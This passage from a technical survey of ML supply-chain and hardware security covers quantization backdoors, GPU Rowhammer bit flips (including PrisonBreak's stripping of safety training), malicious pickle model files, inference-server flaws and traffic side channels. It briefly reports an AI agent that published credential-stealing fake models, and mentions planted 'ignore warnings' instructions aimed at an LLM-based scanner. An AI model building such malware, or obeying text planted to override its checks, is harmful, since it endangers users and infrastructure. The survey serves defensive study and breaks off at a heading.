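and then quantizes W′. In the earlier example with steps of 0.5, a weight of 0.70 rounds to 0.5, so δ is −0.20. With α = 0.5, the weight becomes 0.80 and rounds to 1.0 instead. A weight of 0.55 becomes 0.575 and still rounds to 0.5. The correction therefore mainly affects weights that were already close to a boundary.

The table compares both defences on attacked language models. The numbers in brackets are quality scores, from the coding test HumanEval in the last row and the knowledge test MMLU in the others.

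| Planted behaviour and rounding | No defence | Noise | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, 8-bit | 92.9% (39.3) | 2.7% (37.9) | 0.1% (38.2) |
| McDonald's, NF4 | 89.3% (38.9) | 0.1% (30.7) | 0.1% (31.9) |
| Refusals, FP4 | 60.7% (33.3) | 3.7% (32.8) | 10.3% (30.1) |
| Insecure code, NF4 | 95.3% (13.9) | 36.1% (11.3) | 11.2% (10.6) |

Both defences weaken the attacks considerably, but at four bits they can also greatly reduce the model's accuracy. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25. With either defence, the model in the second row lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

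QVec's results may also be optimistic. Among the values of α that keep accuracy acceptable, its algorithm picks the one with the lowest attack success rate, but a real defender usually can't measure that rate. Yang and colleagues tested QVec against attacks that predate it, so an attacker who adapts to it might do better. On one of their image networks, an earlier defence that changes the rounding directions left a lower attack success rate than QVec in three of four settings.

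QVec also assumes that the quantization program is trustworthy. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor in a clean model only by choosing which way to round the weights, for example by rounding 0.7 up to 1.0 instead of down to 0.5. The attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most cases, with little loss of accuracy. As with a malicious compiler, checking the downloaded weights can't reveal the backdoor.

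## Bit flips and data leaks in GPUs

Another program on the same GPU can sometimes read data that a model leaves behind, or change the model's weights in memory without permission to write there. So even if a company tests its final build, already compiled and quantized, on the GPU it will use, the weights may change after they are loaded.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip must open its whole row, and each opening drains a little charge from the neighbouring rows. The chip regularly refreshes every row, which normally restores the charge before any bit changes. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows thousands of times between two refreshes, until a bit in a neighbouring row flips.

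The damage depends on which bit flips. The common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024).

For a weight of 0.03, E is 9, or 01001 in binary, and the part in brackets is about 1.92, since 1.92 × 2⁻⁶ = 0.03. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11001, or 25, and the weight becomes 1.92 × 2¹⁰, about 1,966. It is now 65,536 times as large and dominates the sum its unit computes. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction would change the weight by only 0.000015. The top exponent bit is zero for any weight between −2 and 2, so almost every weight in a typical network could grow this way.

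Weights stored as 8-bit integers have no exponent, so one bit flip can change a weight by at most about half its range. Attackers therefore usually need more flips than they do with floating-point weights.

### The first flips on an NVIDIA card

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. The target was an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. As a defence, its memory chips track frequently opened rows and refresh their neighbours early. But they can track only 16 rows in each bank, a block of rows that share circuitry, so the attack opened 24 rows in turn. Each row could still be opened about 16,000 times in each 23-millisecond refresh period, more than the roughly 12,300 openings needed to flip the weakest cell.

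After hammering each bank for 30 hours, Lin and colleagues found only eight bit flips in four banks. They found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory (HBM), or on a laptop RTX 3080.

To damage a model with these flips, the attacker has to share the GPU with the victim, with their programs taking turns. The attacker finds a weak cell in memory they control and frees that memory just before the victim loads a model. The memory manager in the experiment reuses freed memory immediately, so the victim's weights land on the weak cell. Lin and colleagues tried four of the flips on five image classifiers, with up to 50 placements each. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit and cut accuracy from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 classes. The other two hit the fraction bits and barely changed accuracy. These figures are the worst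 of the 50 placements, but eight were enough on average for one of the damaging flips.

An operator would soon notice a classifier that gets everything wrong, and could repair it by reloading the model file. Checking the file's signature would not detect the attack, because the attack changes only the copy in memory.

NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. ECC is off by default on many GPUs with GDDR6 memory. On the A6000, it uses about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

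### From one flip to control of the machine

In 2026 three research groups used bit flips to attack page tables instead of weights. A page table maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations, and a program can reach only the memory that its table lists. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can alter them.

Flipping bit k of a physical address moves it by 2ᵏ bytes, so flipping bit 30 moves it by one gigabyte. The attacker places one page table on a weak cell and a second where the altered entry will point. After the flip, the attacker's program can write to the second table as if it were ordinary data, and so give itself access to any location in GPU memory. Each entry also specifies whether the address is in GPU memory or in the computer's main memory. By changing that setting, an attacker can reach main memory too, unless the computer uses an IOMMU,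 which limits the parts of main memory a device can access.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues hammered rows on both sides of the target and several banks at once. This produced an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 when they ran the 2025 method on the same cards. They found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards but on none of eight cards from the next generation, which use a different kind of memory. Once they had mapped a card's weak cells, an ordinary user's program needed an average of 63 seconds to gain read and write access to all of the computer's main memory. NVIDIA again advised them to enable ECC.

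In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the directory that points to the page tables and caused bit flips on the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they got 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on the A6000. Both attacks can reach main memory only if the IOMMU is off, which Schneier describes as the default BIOS setting.

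*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also got past the IOMMU. NVIDIA's driver, which runs with full privileges on the main processor, reads messages from the GPU out of buffers that the IOMMU has to leave open. The driver did not fully check those messages, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could send a malformed one that made the driver overwrite its own memory. This gave the attacker a root shell, and with it full control of the computer.

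Control of GPU memory alone was enough to steal another user's secret cryptographic keys and copy a language model's weights. Lin and colleagues also changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and cut image classifiers' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Comparing the weights in memory with the original file would not have revealed the attack, because it altered the code that uses the weights. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice.

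| Attack | Cards with flips | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | No effect on this attack | Ruins another user's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Reads and writes all main memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | Off | Off | Root shell, shown on the 3060 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On or off | Root shell |
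| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On, for the A6000 | On or off, depending on the flips | Root access |

### How enough flips defeat error correction

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented in November, describes the last attack in the table, which undermines NVIDIA's main advice. The simplest code of the type these cards use stores four copies of each bit, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one copy of a 0 flips, the result is 0001, which is closest to 0000, so the hardware can repair it. Two flips give 0011, which is equally close to both, so the hardware can only report an error. Three flips give 0111, which is closest to 1111, so the hardware changes it to the wrong value without reporting an error. NVIDIA's actual code is undocumented, but the researchers inferred that it protects each 16 bytes of data with one extra byte. To defeat the correction, two or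 three flips must therefore fall within the same 16 bytes, which requires a very large number of flips.

Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which they opened only to overload the chip's defence. GPUThor opens the rows next to the target up to 6.6 times as often. The GPU tends to merge repeated requests for the same row, so the attack spreads them over separate groups of threads and different parts of the row. The chip's defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so the attack can hammer hard for five intervals and open only decoys in the sixth. With ECC off, this produced 73,000 to 378,000 flips per gigabyte on the four cards. These included 387 double flips and two triple flips in the 16 banks tested.

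Only the A6000 could be tested with ECC, since the other cards were rented and the provider didn't let customers switch it on. About once an hour, a double flip triggered an error that stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. If each recovery took 18 minutes, the card would be out of service for over five hours a day.

Double flips also allowed a break-in. After the hardware detects one, programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can use the corrupted page table. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker can take over the computer in less than one millisecond. One triple flip caused no crash and gave the researchers root access even with the IOMMU on.

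The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the attack gives root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but Lin and colleagues showed this only on their own A6000. ECC still makes the attack much harder. Finding a usable flip and taking over an A6000 took about a minute without ECC, whereas the preparation alone took about four days with it. A stream of corrected errors can also alert an administrator, although the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. According to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, NVIDIA still recommends ECC, along with an IOMMU, error-count monitoring and restrictions on untrusted programs.

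Large language models mostly run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, and neither the 2025 nor the 2026 experiments produced flips on the HBM cards tested. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the 2025 paper cites laboratory tests in which bits flipped in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 openings, and error correction inside newer chips can hide single flips from a tester. All these attacks require the attacker to run code on the GPU, so someone who can only send requests to the email assistant can't use them.

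### Flips chosen for their effect

An attacker who knows the weights can choose a flip that leaves the model working. OneFlip, which Li, Meng and others presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, plants a backdoor in an image classifier with one flip. It searches for a suitable weight in the last layer, where each weight connects one internal feature to one class. Suppose such a weight is 0.07. In 32-bit format, flipping one of its lower exponent bits makes it 16 times as large, or 1.12. If the feature is normally around 0.1, the class's logit rises by only about 0.1 and few answers change. The attacker then uses gradients to design an image pattern that raises the feature to a high value, such as 20. With that pattern, the weight adds 22.4 to the logit instead of 1.4, and the model chooses the attacker's class.

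OneFlip's attack success rate averaged 99.6%, and accuracy on normal images fell by an average of 0.06%. Scanning the model file would not reveal the backdoor, since it doesn't exist until the bit is flipped. The attacker needs the weights and a memory cell that flips in the right place and in the right direction. OneFlip targeted ordinary computer memory, where years of research have produced far more flips than the early GPU attacks did.

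Attackers can also flip bits in a model's compiled code. In the machine code of ordinary PC processors, "jump if equal" and "jump if not equal" differ by a single bit, so one flip can reverse a decision in the program. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, presented at NDSS in 2025, Chen, Liu and others searched 16 compiled image networks for such bits. Their attacker knew only the network's structure, which is often public, and not its weights. The search worked without the weights because programs compiled from the same structure share much of their code, so a bit that is vulnerable in one is often vulnerable in another. In tests on real memory, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a network to random guessing. This was also true of quantized networks, because rounding the weights does not protect the code. Earlier attacks on the weights of quantized networks had needed 23 times as many flips.

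For language models, the most worrying bit flips remove safety training. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and others, 2025) searched ten open models for the bits whose flips most increase the probability of answering harmful requests. With 5 to 25 flips, the models complied with 80% to 98% of such requests and stayed about as capable as before. In a test with real Rowhammer flips on a GPU with GDDR6 memory, five models complied with 69% to 91% of the requests. Every user of an altered copy would get a model that answers most harmful requests, even if the company running it had tested the original's refusals.

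### What a neighbour can read

Some GPUs leak data without any hammering. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPUs have a small, fast scratch memory for intermediate results, and the affected ones didn't clear it between programs. An attacker could run a short program that copied whatever the previous program had left there.

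On one AMD card, a language model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 MB for each request. The leaked data included the hidden state that enters the model's last layer. If the model is public, an attacker can run that layer and recover each token of the reply. Sorensen and Khlaaf reconstructed another user's conversation almost perfectly. Clearing the scratch memory after each program fixes the leak. NVIDIA's GPUs were not affected.

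Clearing memory doesn't hide when a program uses it. *Not so Refreshing* describes a side channel in refresh management, a newer defence against Rowhammer that makes a heavily used memory bank pause for extra refreshes. Because these pauses depend on how heavily programs use the memory, attackers can use them to spy on other programs.

Patterns of memory use can reveal a network's structure, because different layers read and write different amounts of data. DeepSniffer, which Xing Hu and others published in 2020, recovered the sequence of layers from traffic between a GPU and its memory. Transfer attacks that used the recovered structure fooled the target 75.9% of the time, compared with at most 25.5% when the attackers had to guess the structure.

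An attacker with physical access can learn even more. In 2019 Batina and others recovered the structure and weights of small networks by measuring electromagnetic signals from a microcontroller. Leaks of this information matter most for proprietary models. The company with the email assistant uses public weights, so leaked prompts and replies would harm it more.

### Confidential computing and what attestation proves

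Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and the GPU accepts only encrypted traffic from it. NVIDIA has offered this mode since the H100. This mode also assigns the whole GPU to one customer, which prevents another tenant's data from sharing a memory bank with the victim's, as the 2025 Rowhammer paper points out. GPUBreach lists it as unknown whether its attack would work in this mode.

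Attestation gives the customer evidence that the protection is on. The customer sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with a hash of the loaded software, using a private key whose certificate comes from the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value before sending any private data. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.

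If the key is secret, a valid attestation shows that a genuine chip started exactly that software. If the hash also covers the weights, customers of cloud models could check whether the provider is running the model it advertises, which they usually can't do. But the attestation doesn't show that the software is safe or that the model has no backdoor, and a hash taken at start-up doesn't reveal a bit that flips later.

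In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and others showed with TEE.fail that the key may not stay secret. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory module and its circuit board and records the encrypted traffic. Intel and AMD encrypt main memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them and use them to work out secrets inside a computation.

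One such secret is the one-time number k in a digital signature. In the widely used ECDSA scheme, the signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, with

s = (h + r · d)/k, and therefore d = (s · k − h)/r,

where h is the hash of the signed message, d is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a known number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate the private key. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server and could then forge attestations for machines with no protection at all. They also used the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, so that a customer could see a valid attestation while the GPU ran the work unprotected.

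The attack requires physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD both exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. But a dishonest operator or its staff could carry it out, and customers buy confidential computing largely to avoid having to trust them. An attacker can also use a key stolen from one machine to forge attestations for another until the manufacturer revokes the key, and an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the machine is or who can open its case.

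## Code execution through model files and inference servers

Rowhammer attackers first have to get a program running on the victim's GPU. A downloaded model file can contain such a program, which starts as soon as someone loads the file. Some inference servers also run code that strangers send over the network. Both problems often come from pickle, a Python file format.

### How loading a model can run a program

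Pickle is Python's standard way of saving an object, such as a trained model. It stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small interpreter runs them when someone loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions import a function by name from any Python library on the machine, and others call that function with arguments from the file.

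A harmless file might import a function that reads weights and call it with the name of the weights file, but a malicious one can import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with the attacker's command. The command runs during loading, before the model receives any input. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that use this method to steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine.

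Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, and independent auditors have examined it. GGUF files also store data instead of instructions.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models seem to use pickle less often, although the second figure excludes older models that people still download. The shift away from pickle is incomplete, since one of OpenAI's pickle-based models had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

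### What loaders and scanners miss

PyTorch now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default, which allows only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested this mode on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked all the malicious models, but also 95 of the harmless ones. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need and allows only those. It also blocked all the malicious models, but only 51 of the harmless ones.

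Scanners usually compare the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones and warn the user if any match. In the same test, the scanner ModelScan missed 9 of the 84 malicious models, some of which used functions that weren't on its list. ModelTracer, which loads the model and monitors what it does, missed 40 because it checked for only four kinds of system call and did not check for files being read or changed.

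A longer list of flagged functions catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, because many functions have both harmless and harmful uses. For example, the files for YOLO image models use a general Python function to rebuild the model, and attackers use the same function. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey unsafe, but manual inspection found all 21 harmless. Qin and colleagues then compared four scanners, including their own, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless models.

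| Scanner | Models it could scan | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns cover only the models each scanner could read. PickleScan's 0% therefore leaves out seven attack files packaged in ways that machine-learning frameworks could open but the three older scanners couldn't.

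DITTO imitates the pickle interpreter without calling any suspicious function. It records what the file would have done and asks a language model whether that looks like an attack. The verdict depends heavily on which language model is used. When Qin and colleagues replaced their default model with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks. The attacker also writes part of the text that the language model reads, and so can plant instructions in it. In a preliminary test, an instruction to ignore warnings didn't fool DITTO, but a more carefully designed one might.

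Restricted loading isn't a complete defence either. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files past PyTorch's default loader and many of the ten scanners they tried.

### Code that comes with the weights

Safetensors protects only the weights file, and a model repository usually contains other files too. Some models need their own Python code because the loading library doesn't support their design. Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, is supposed to run such code only if the user sets the option trust_remote_code to True. The default is False, and many companies forbid changing it.

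In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a way around this option. Its write-up, *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, traces the flaw to the configuration file, which lists settings such as vocabulary size. Transformers copied every setting into its internal state, including private settings that only the library was supposed to change. One of these selected the code for attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones. If that setting contained the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded Python code from there and ran it, even with trust_remote_code set to False.

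A malicious publisher therefore needed to add only one line to the configuration file, and the model would still load normally. The developers had protected only the public version of this setting. When Transformers read a configuration file, it replaced that version with the user's own choice but left the private version unchanged.

The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2, but only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. The affected versions had about 232 million downloads before version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in March 2026. Far fewer people were at risk than that figure suggests, because kernels had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period and automated systems download the same software repeatedly. The fix came out three months before the disclosure, which SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) dates to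 4 June, but affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

Similar flaws also appeared elsewhere in Hugging Face's software. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another part of Transformers in which a model could override the user's refusal to run remote code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three such flaws in the company's library for image generators. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes a milder one in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026). Transformers saved a repository's Python file to disk before asking for consent. It didn't run the file, but a later load might. As of 1 September, Hugging Face had not supplied a patch.

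Another route is the chat template, a short script stored with the model that arranges the system prompt and messages in the format the model expects. A malicious template can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights. If the software runs templates without restrictions, a template may also be able to run other code.

Malicious models seem to be rare on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November scan of all 3.27 million public models there, which found five malicious GGUF repositories with 2,428 downloads in total. Their files contained poisoned chat templates and a Windows trojan, in some cases stored after the last weights, in a part of the file that loaders don't read. Loading the weights doesn't run a program stored there, so the attacker needs another way to launch it. The scan would have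 missed attacks it didn't recognise and repositories that were no longer online that day.

A short-lived repository can reach many people. Pluto Security cites a fake privacy tool that collected about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although users had to run its script themselves to be infected. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake models that mined cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no neural network.

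Attackers have also started to automate this work. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), in November an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with trust_remote_code set to True. The first credentials it stole came from the agent's own machine. Five hours later, a second fake model, which had no weights, drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled all 13 of the agent's repositories that day, and investigators found no real victims.

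### Servers that trust every sender

A large model often runs on several GPUs or machines, and the programs that run its parts exchange messages through sockets, which are points where a program accepts connections. Developers often assumed that only other parts of the same server would connect, so they left out authentication. Many used the messaging library ZeroMQ, which has a function that receives a Python object and immediately decodes it with pickle. Anyone who can reach such a socket can run code on the server.

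Researchers at Oligo Security called this pattern ShadowMQ. According to BeyondMachines, it began with a flaw in Meta's Llama software (CVE-2024-50050). Cyberwarzone reports that developers had copied the unsafe code into several other projects, including vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

The same mistake reappeared in 2026 in SGLang, another inference server. Orca Security described sockets that accepted unauthenticated connections from any network when certain optional features were on. CERT/CC recommended that projects avoid pickle altogether. SGLang's developers fixed the sockets Orca described, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), published in July, describes another in a different part of the program.

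LMCache stores key-value caches so that several inference processes can share them. When it runs as a separate server, it receives messages in MessagePack, a format that normally contains only data, but LMCache had added a type of content that used pickle. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains that the server decoded this content before checking the message type, so a check that would have rejected the message came too late. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* reports the same ordering error in LMDeploy, another inference server.

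By default, only programs on the same machine could connect to LMCache, but the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the socket to every network the machine was on. In the official container images, LMCache also ran as root, the user with the most privileges. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw on 7 October, before a fix existed. By 16 October, the developers had released version 0.5.6, which OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) lists as the fix. This version replaces pickle with a fixed list of permitted data types and no longer runs as root in the containers, and its examples no longer open the socket to other machines.

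llama.cpp, which is written in C++, had a flaw unrelated to pickle in its RPC server, which lets one computer use another's memory and processors to run a model. Clients can ask the server to copy a tensor, an array of numbers, to a given address. The server has to check that the address lies inside the block of memory it has set aside for the client. The check did not cover destination tensors with no elements, probably because an empty array seems to need no space. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), which repeats the description in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could then write outside that memory without logging in, and so crash the server or run code on it.

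### Using up memory and computing time

An attacker who can't run code on a server may still be able to stop it from working. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs chosen to make a network use as much energy or time as possible. Their attacks increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200.

One way to make a language model use more memory and computation is to send unusual text that the tokenizer splits into many short tokens. A thousand characters of ordinary English make about 250 tokens. If a text of the same length splits into 1,000 tokens, it takes four times as much memory in the key-value cache. The model also makes about 16 times as many comparisons, because it compares each token with all the earlier ones.

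Long replies can occupy even more memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ten 32,000-token requests together need about 40 GB of cache. Operators can limit the number of tokens per request and per customer, but a low limit also blocks honest customers with long documents.

Token limits don't help if the server runs out of memory before the model receives its input. A single-colour picture of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 GB of memory at three bytes per pixel, but can fit in a compressed file of less than 10 MB. Image software therefore normally refuses to open pictures above a certain size. In vLLM, the code for one family of models, Nemotron-VL, changed this limit for the whole program. As a result, anyone able to send images could exhaust the server's memory without logging in, as Ferris (2026) explains in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*. Ferris dates the fix to late October,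 but vLLM had already reached version 0.30.0 in September, so operators who kept up to date probably had the fix by then.

LMDeploy had a similar weakness in a function that prepares connections between servers. According to OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-137657, outsiders could make it allocate memory without limit.

| Software | Flaw | What an outsider could do | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Run code | Fixed in 0.5.10 |
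| LMDeploy | Pickle decoding | Run code | Fixed in 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Run code | Fixed in 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | Crash the server or run code | Fixed in build b12658 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-116177 | Exhaust memory | Fixed in 0.25.0 |
| vLLM connected to LMCache | CVE-2026-105756 | Crash the server with one request | Fixed in 0.30.0 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-137657 | Exhaust memory | 0.9.0 to 0.18.0 affected |

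### Exposed servers and real attacks

These flaws matter most on servers that strangers can reach. In January 2026, the research groups SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama and were open to the internet. The count covers about ten months, so not all of these computers were online at once. An open server also may not have any of the flaws in the table.

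In late November, there were no known attacks using the llama.cpp flaw or the LMDeploy memory flaw. This is weak evidence of safety, because both flaws had only just become public and an operator may not notice an attack. JFrog's advisory on LMCache, for instance, gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already broken in.

The clearest reports of real attacks concern LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers and often holds a company's access keys for all of them. Torres (2026), in *3 flaws exploited*, reports that the security company VulnCheck listed three LiteLLM flaws as exploited in November, citing public reports of attacks. Neither the US nor the EU government catalogue of exploited flaws included them.

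### Isolation, signatures and inventories

The company with the email assistant can avoid most attacks through weights files by accepting only safetensors or GGUF. If it needs a pickle model, it can convert the file to safetensors. Any program hidden in the pickle file would still run during the conversion, so the company should do this on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access. It should then delete the original file. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers often keep a pickle file next to the converted one.

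The same isolation would have limited the damage from the Transformers flaw, because the library couldn't have downloaded the attacker's code without network access. An inference server can't be isolated so completely, because it has to answer requests, but its internal sockets can stay on a private network. A firewall alone leaves those sockets reachable from any machine on that network that an attacker has taken over. Each process should therefore prove its identity, for example with a secret key, before the server decodes any data that process sends.

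Signatures protect models on their way from publisher to user. The publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. The list needs to include the configuration, templates and code as well as the weights. Even then, the signature covers only the listed files. In the Transformers case, the configuration pointed to code in a second repository, and an attacker could have changed that code at any time without invalidating a signature on the first.

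A release can have a valid signature even if an attacker has broken into the publisher's systems or the model contains a backdoor. Markovic (2026) reports in *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* that a release of LiteLLM on its usual download sites contained malware that stole cloud logins and AI keys. An attacker who controls a project's release process may also be able to sign a malicious release. Once engineers quantize or compile a model, the original signature no longer matches, so the company has to test and sign its own build.

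A component inventory lists every package, model and version that a system uses. A company with one could have checked within minutes whether any of its machines combined an affected version of Transformers with the kernels package, which some installation options add automatically. The check depends on accurate information about which versions are affected, and sources differ on this. Pluto Security gives 4.56.0 as the first affected version, whereas the official description quoted in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42943 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) covers every version before 5.3.0. A tool that relies on the official description would therefore also flag versions before 4.56.0, which Pluto Security says never contained the flaw.

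## What packet sizes and response times reveal

An attacker who can't run code on a model's server may still be able to watch its traffic. Internet providers, governments and people on the same Wi-Fi network can record the size and arrival time of every encrypted packet. Those records can reveal the topic of a conversation, and sometimes part of its text. Another customer of the same service can also get information from the server's response times, without access to the network.

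### Why encryption leaves a trace

Web services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. The ciphers that TLS normally uses today scramble a message without hiding its length:

ciphertext length = plaintext length + a constant.

A language model's reply leaks more information than most traffic because the server usually streams it, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. This lets the user start reading at once, but it also gives an observer a separate measurement for each token.

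Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024) gives an example from a reply about Portugal. The token "Port" travelled in a packet of 95 bytes and "ug" in one of 93, so the constant was 91. With the same constant, a short reply about a rash would produce these packets:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
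| Characters, including the space before a word | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Packet size in bytes | 92 | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 92 |

Some services send the whole reply so far with every new token. The observer then subtracts each packet's size from that of the next to get the same list.

Different sentences can produce the same list. If every word is one token, "I know that cooking pasta will help." has the same pattern. To recover text, an attacker also needs to know what assistants tend to write.

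### From token lengths to text

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained small language models on more than half a million GPT-4 replies to translate lists of token lengths into sentences. A token of length one is nearly always punctuation, because even the token for "a" normally includes a space, so the lengths also show roughly where sentences end. One model predicted the first sentence of a reply, and a second predicted each later sentence, using the previous prediction as context.

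First sentences were the easiest to recover because assistants often open with stock phrases. In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the attack recovered 27% of first sentences almost word for word and identified the topic of 53%. The abstract presents these figures as shares of all responses, but the attack identified the topic only 38% of the time over whole replies. For prompts on topics missing from the training data, it identified the topic of 28% of first sentences.

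The standard for a correct topic was generous. It counted as successes a sentence about alcohol and liver function reconstructed as one about alcohol and sleep patterns, and a sentence about foods that help mental focus reconstructed as one about foods that help with weight loss. Cloudflare points out that attackers can't check a guess against the real text. Its engineers reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied greatly across other replies and models.

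### Bursts from speculative decoding

Timing can leak information even if all packets are the same size. In speculative decoding, a fast method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. Predictable text therefore arrives in bursts of several tokens, and unusual text arrives more slowly. The sequence of burst sizes, such as 4, 1, 3, 1, depends on what the model is writing.

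Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) collects two studies of this leak. In the first, Carlini and Nasr identified conversation topics, such as medical advice or coding help, with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On those systems, an attacker who interfered instead of only listening could also recover phone numbers or credit card numbers. On ChatGPT and Claude, Carlini and Nasr could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

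In the second study, *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, the observer tried to identify a user's prompt from a list of 50 known ones. With little randomness in the model's output, the observer succeeded 78% to 100% of the time across four decoding methods, compared with 2% for random guessing. With more randomness, the rate fell to 24% for one method but stayed at 99.6% for another. Picking from a known list is much easier than recognising a prompt the observer has never seen.

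### Looking for one topic

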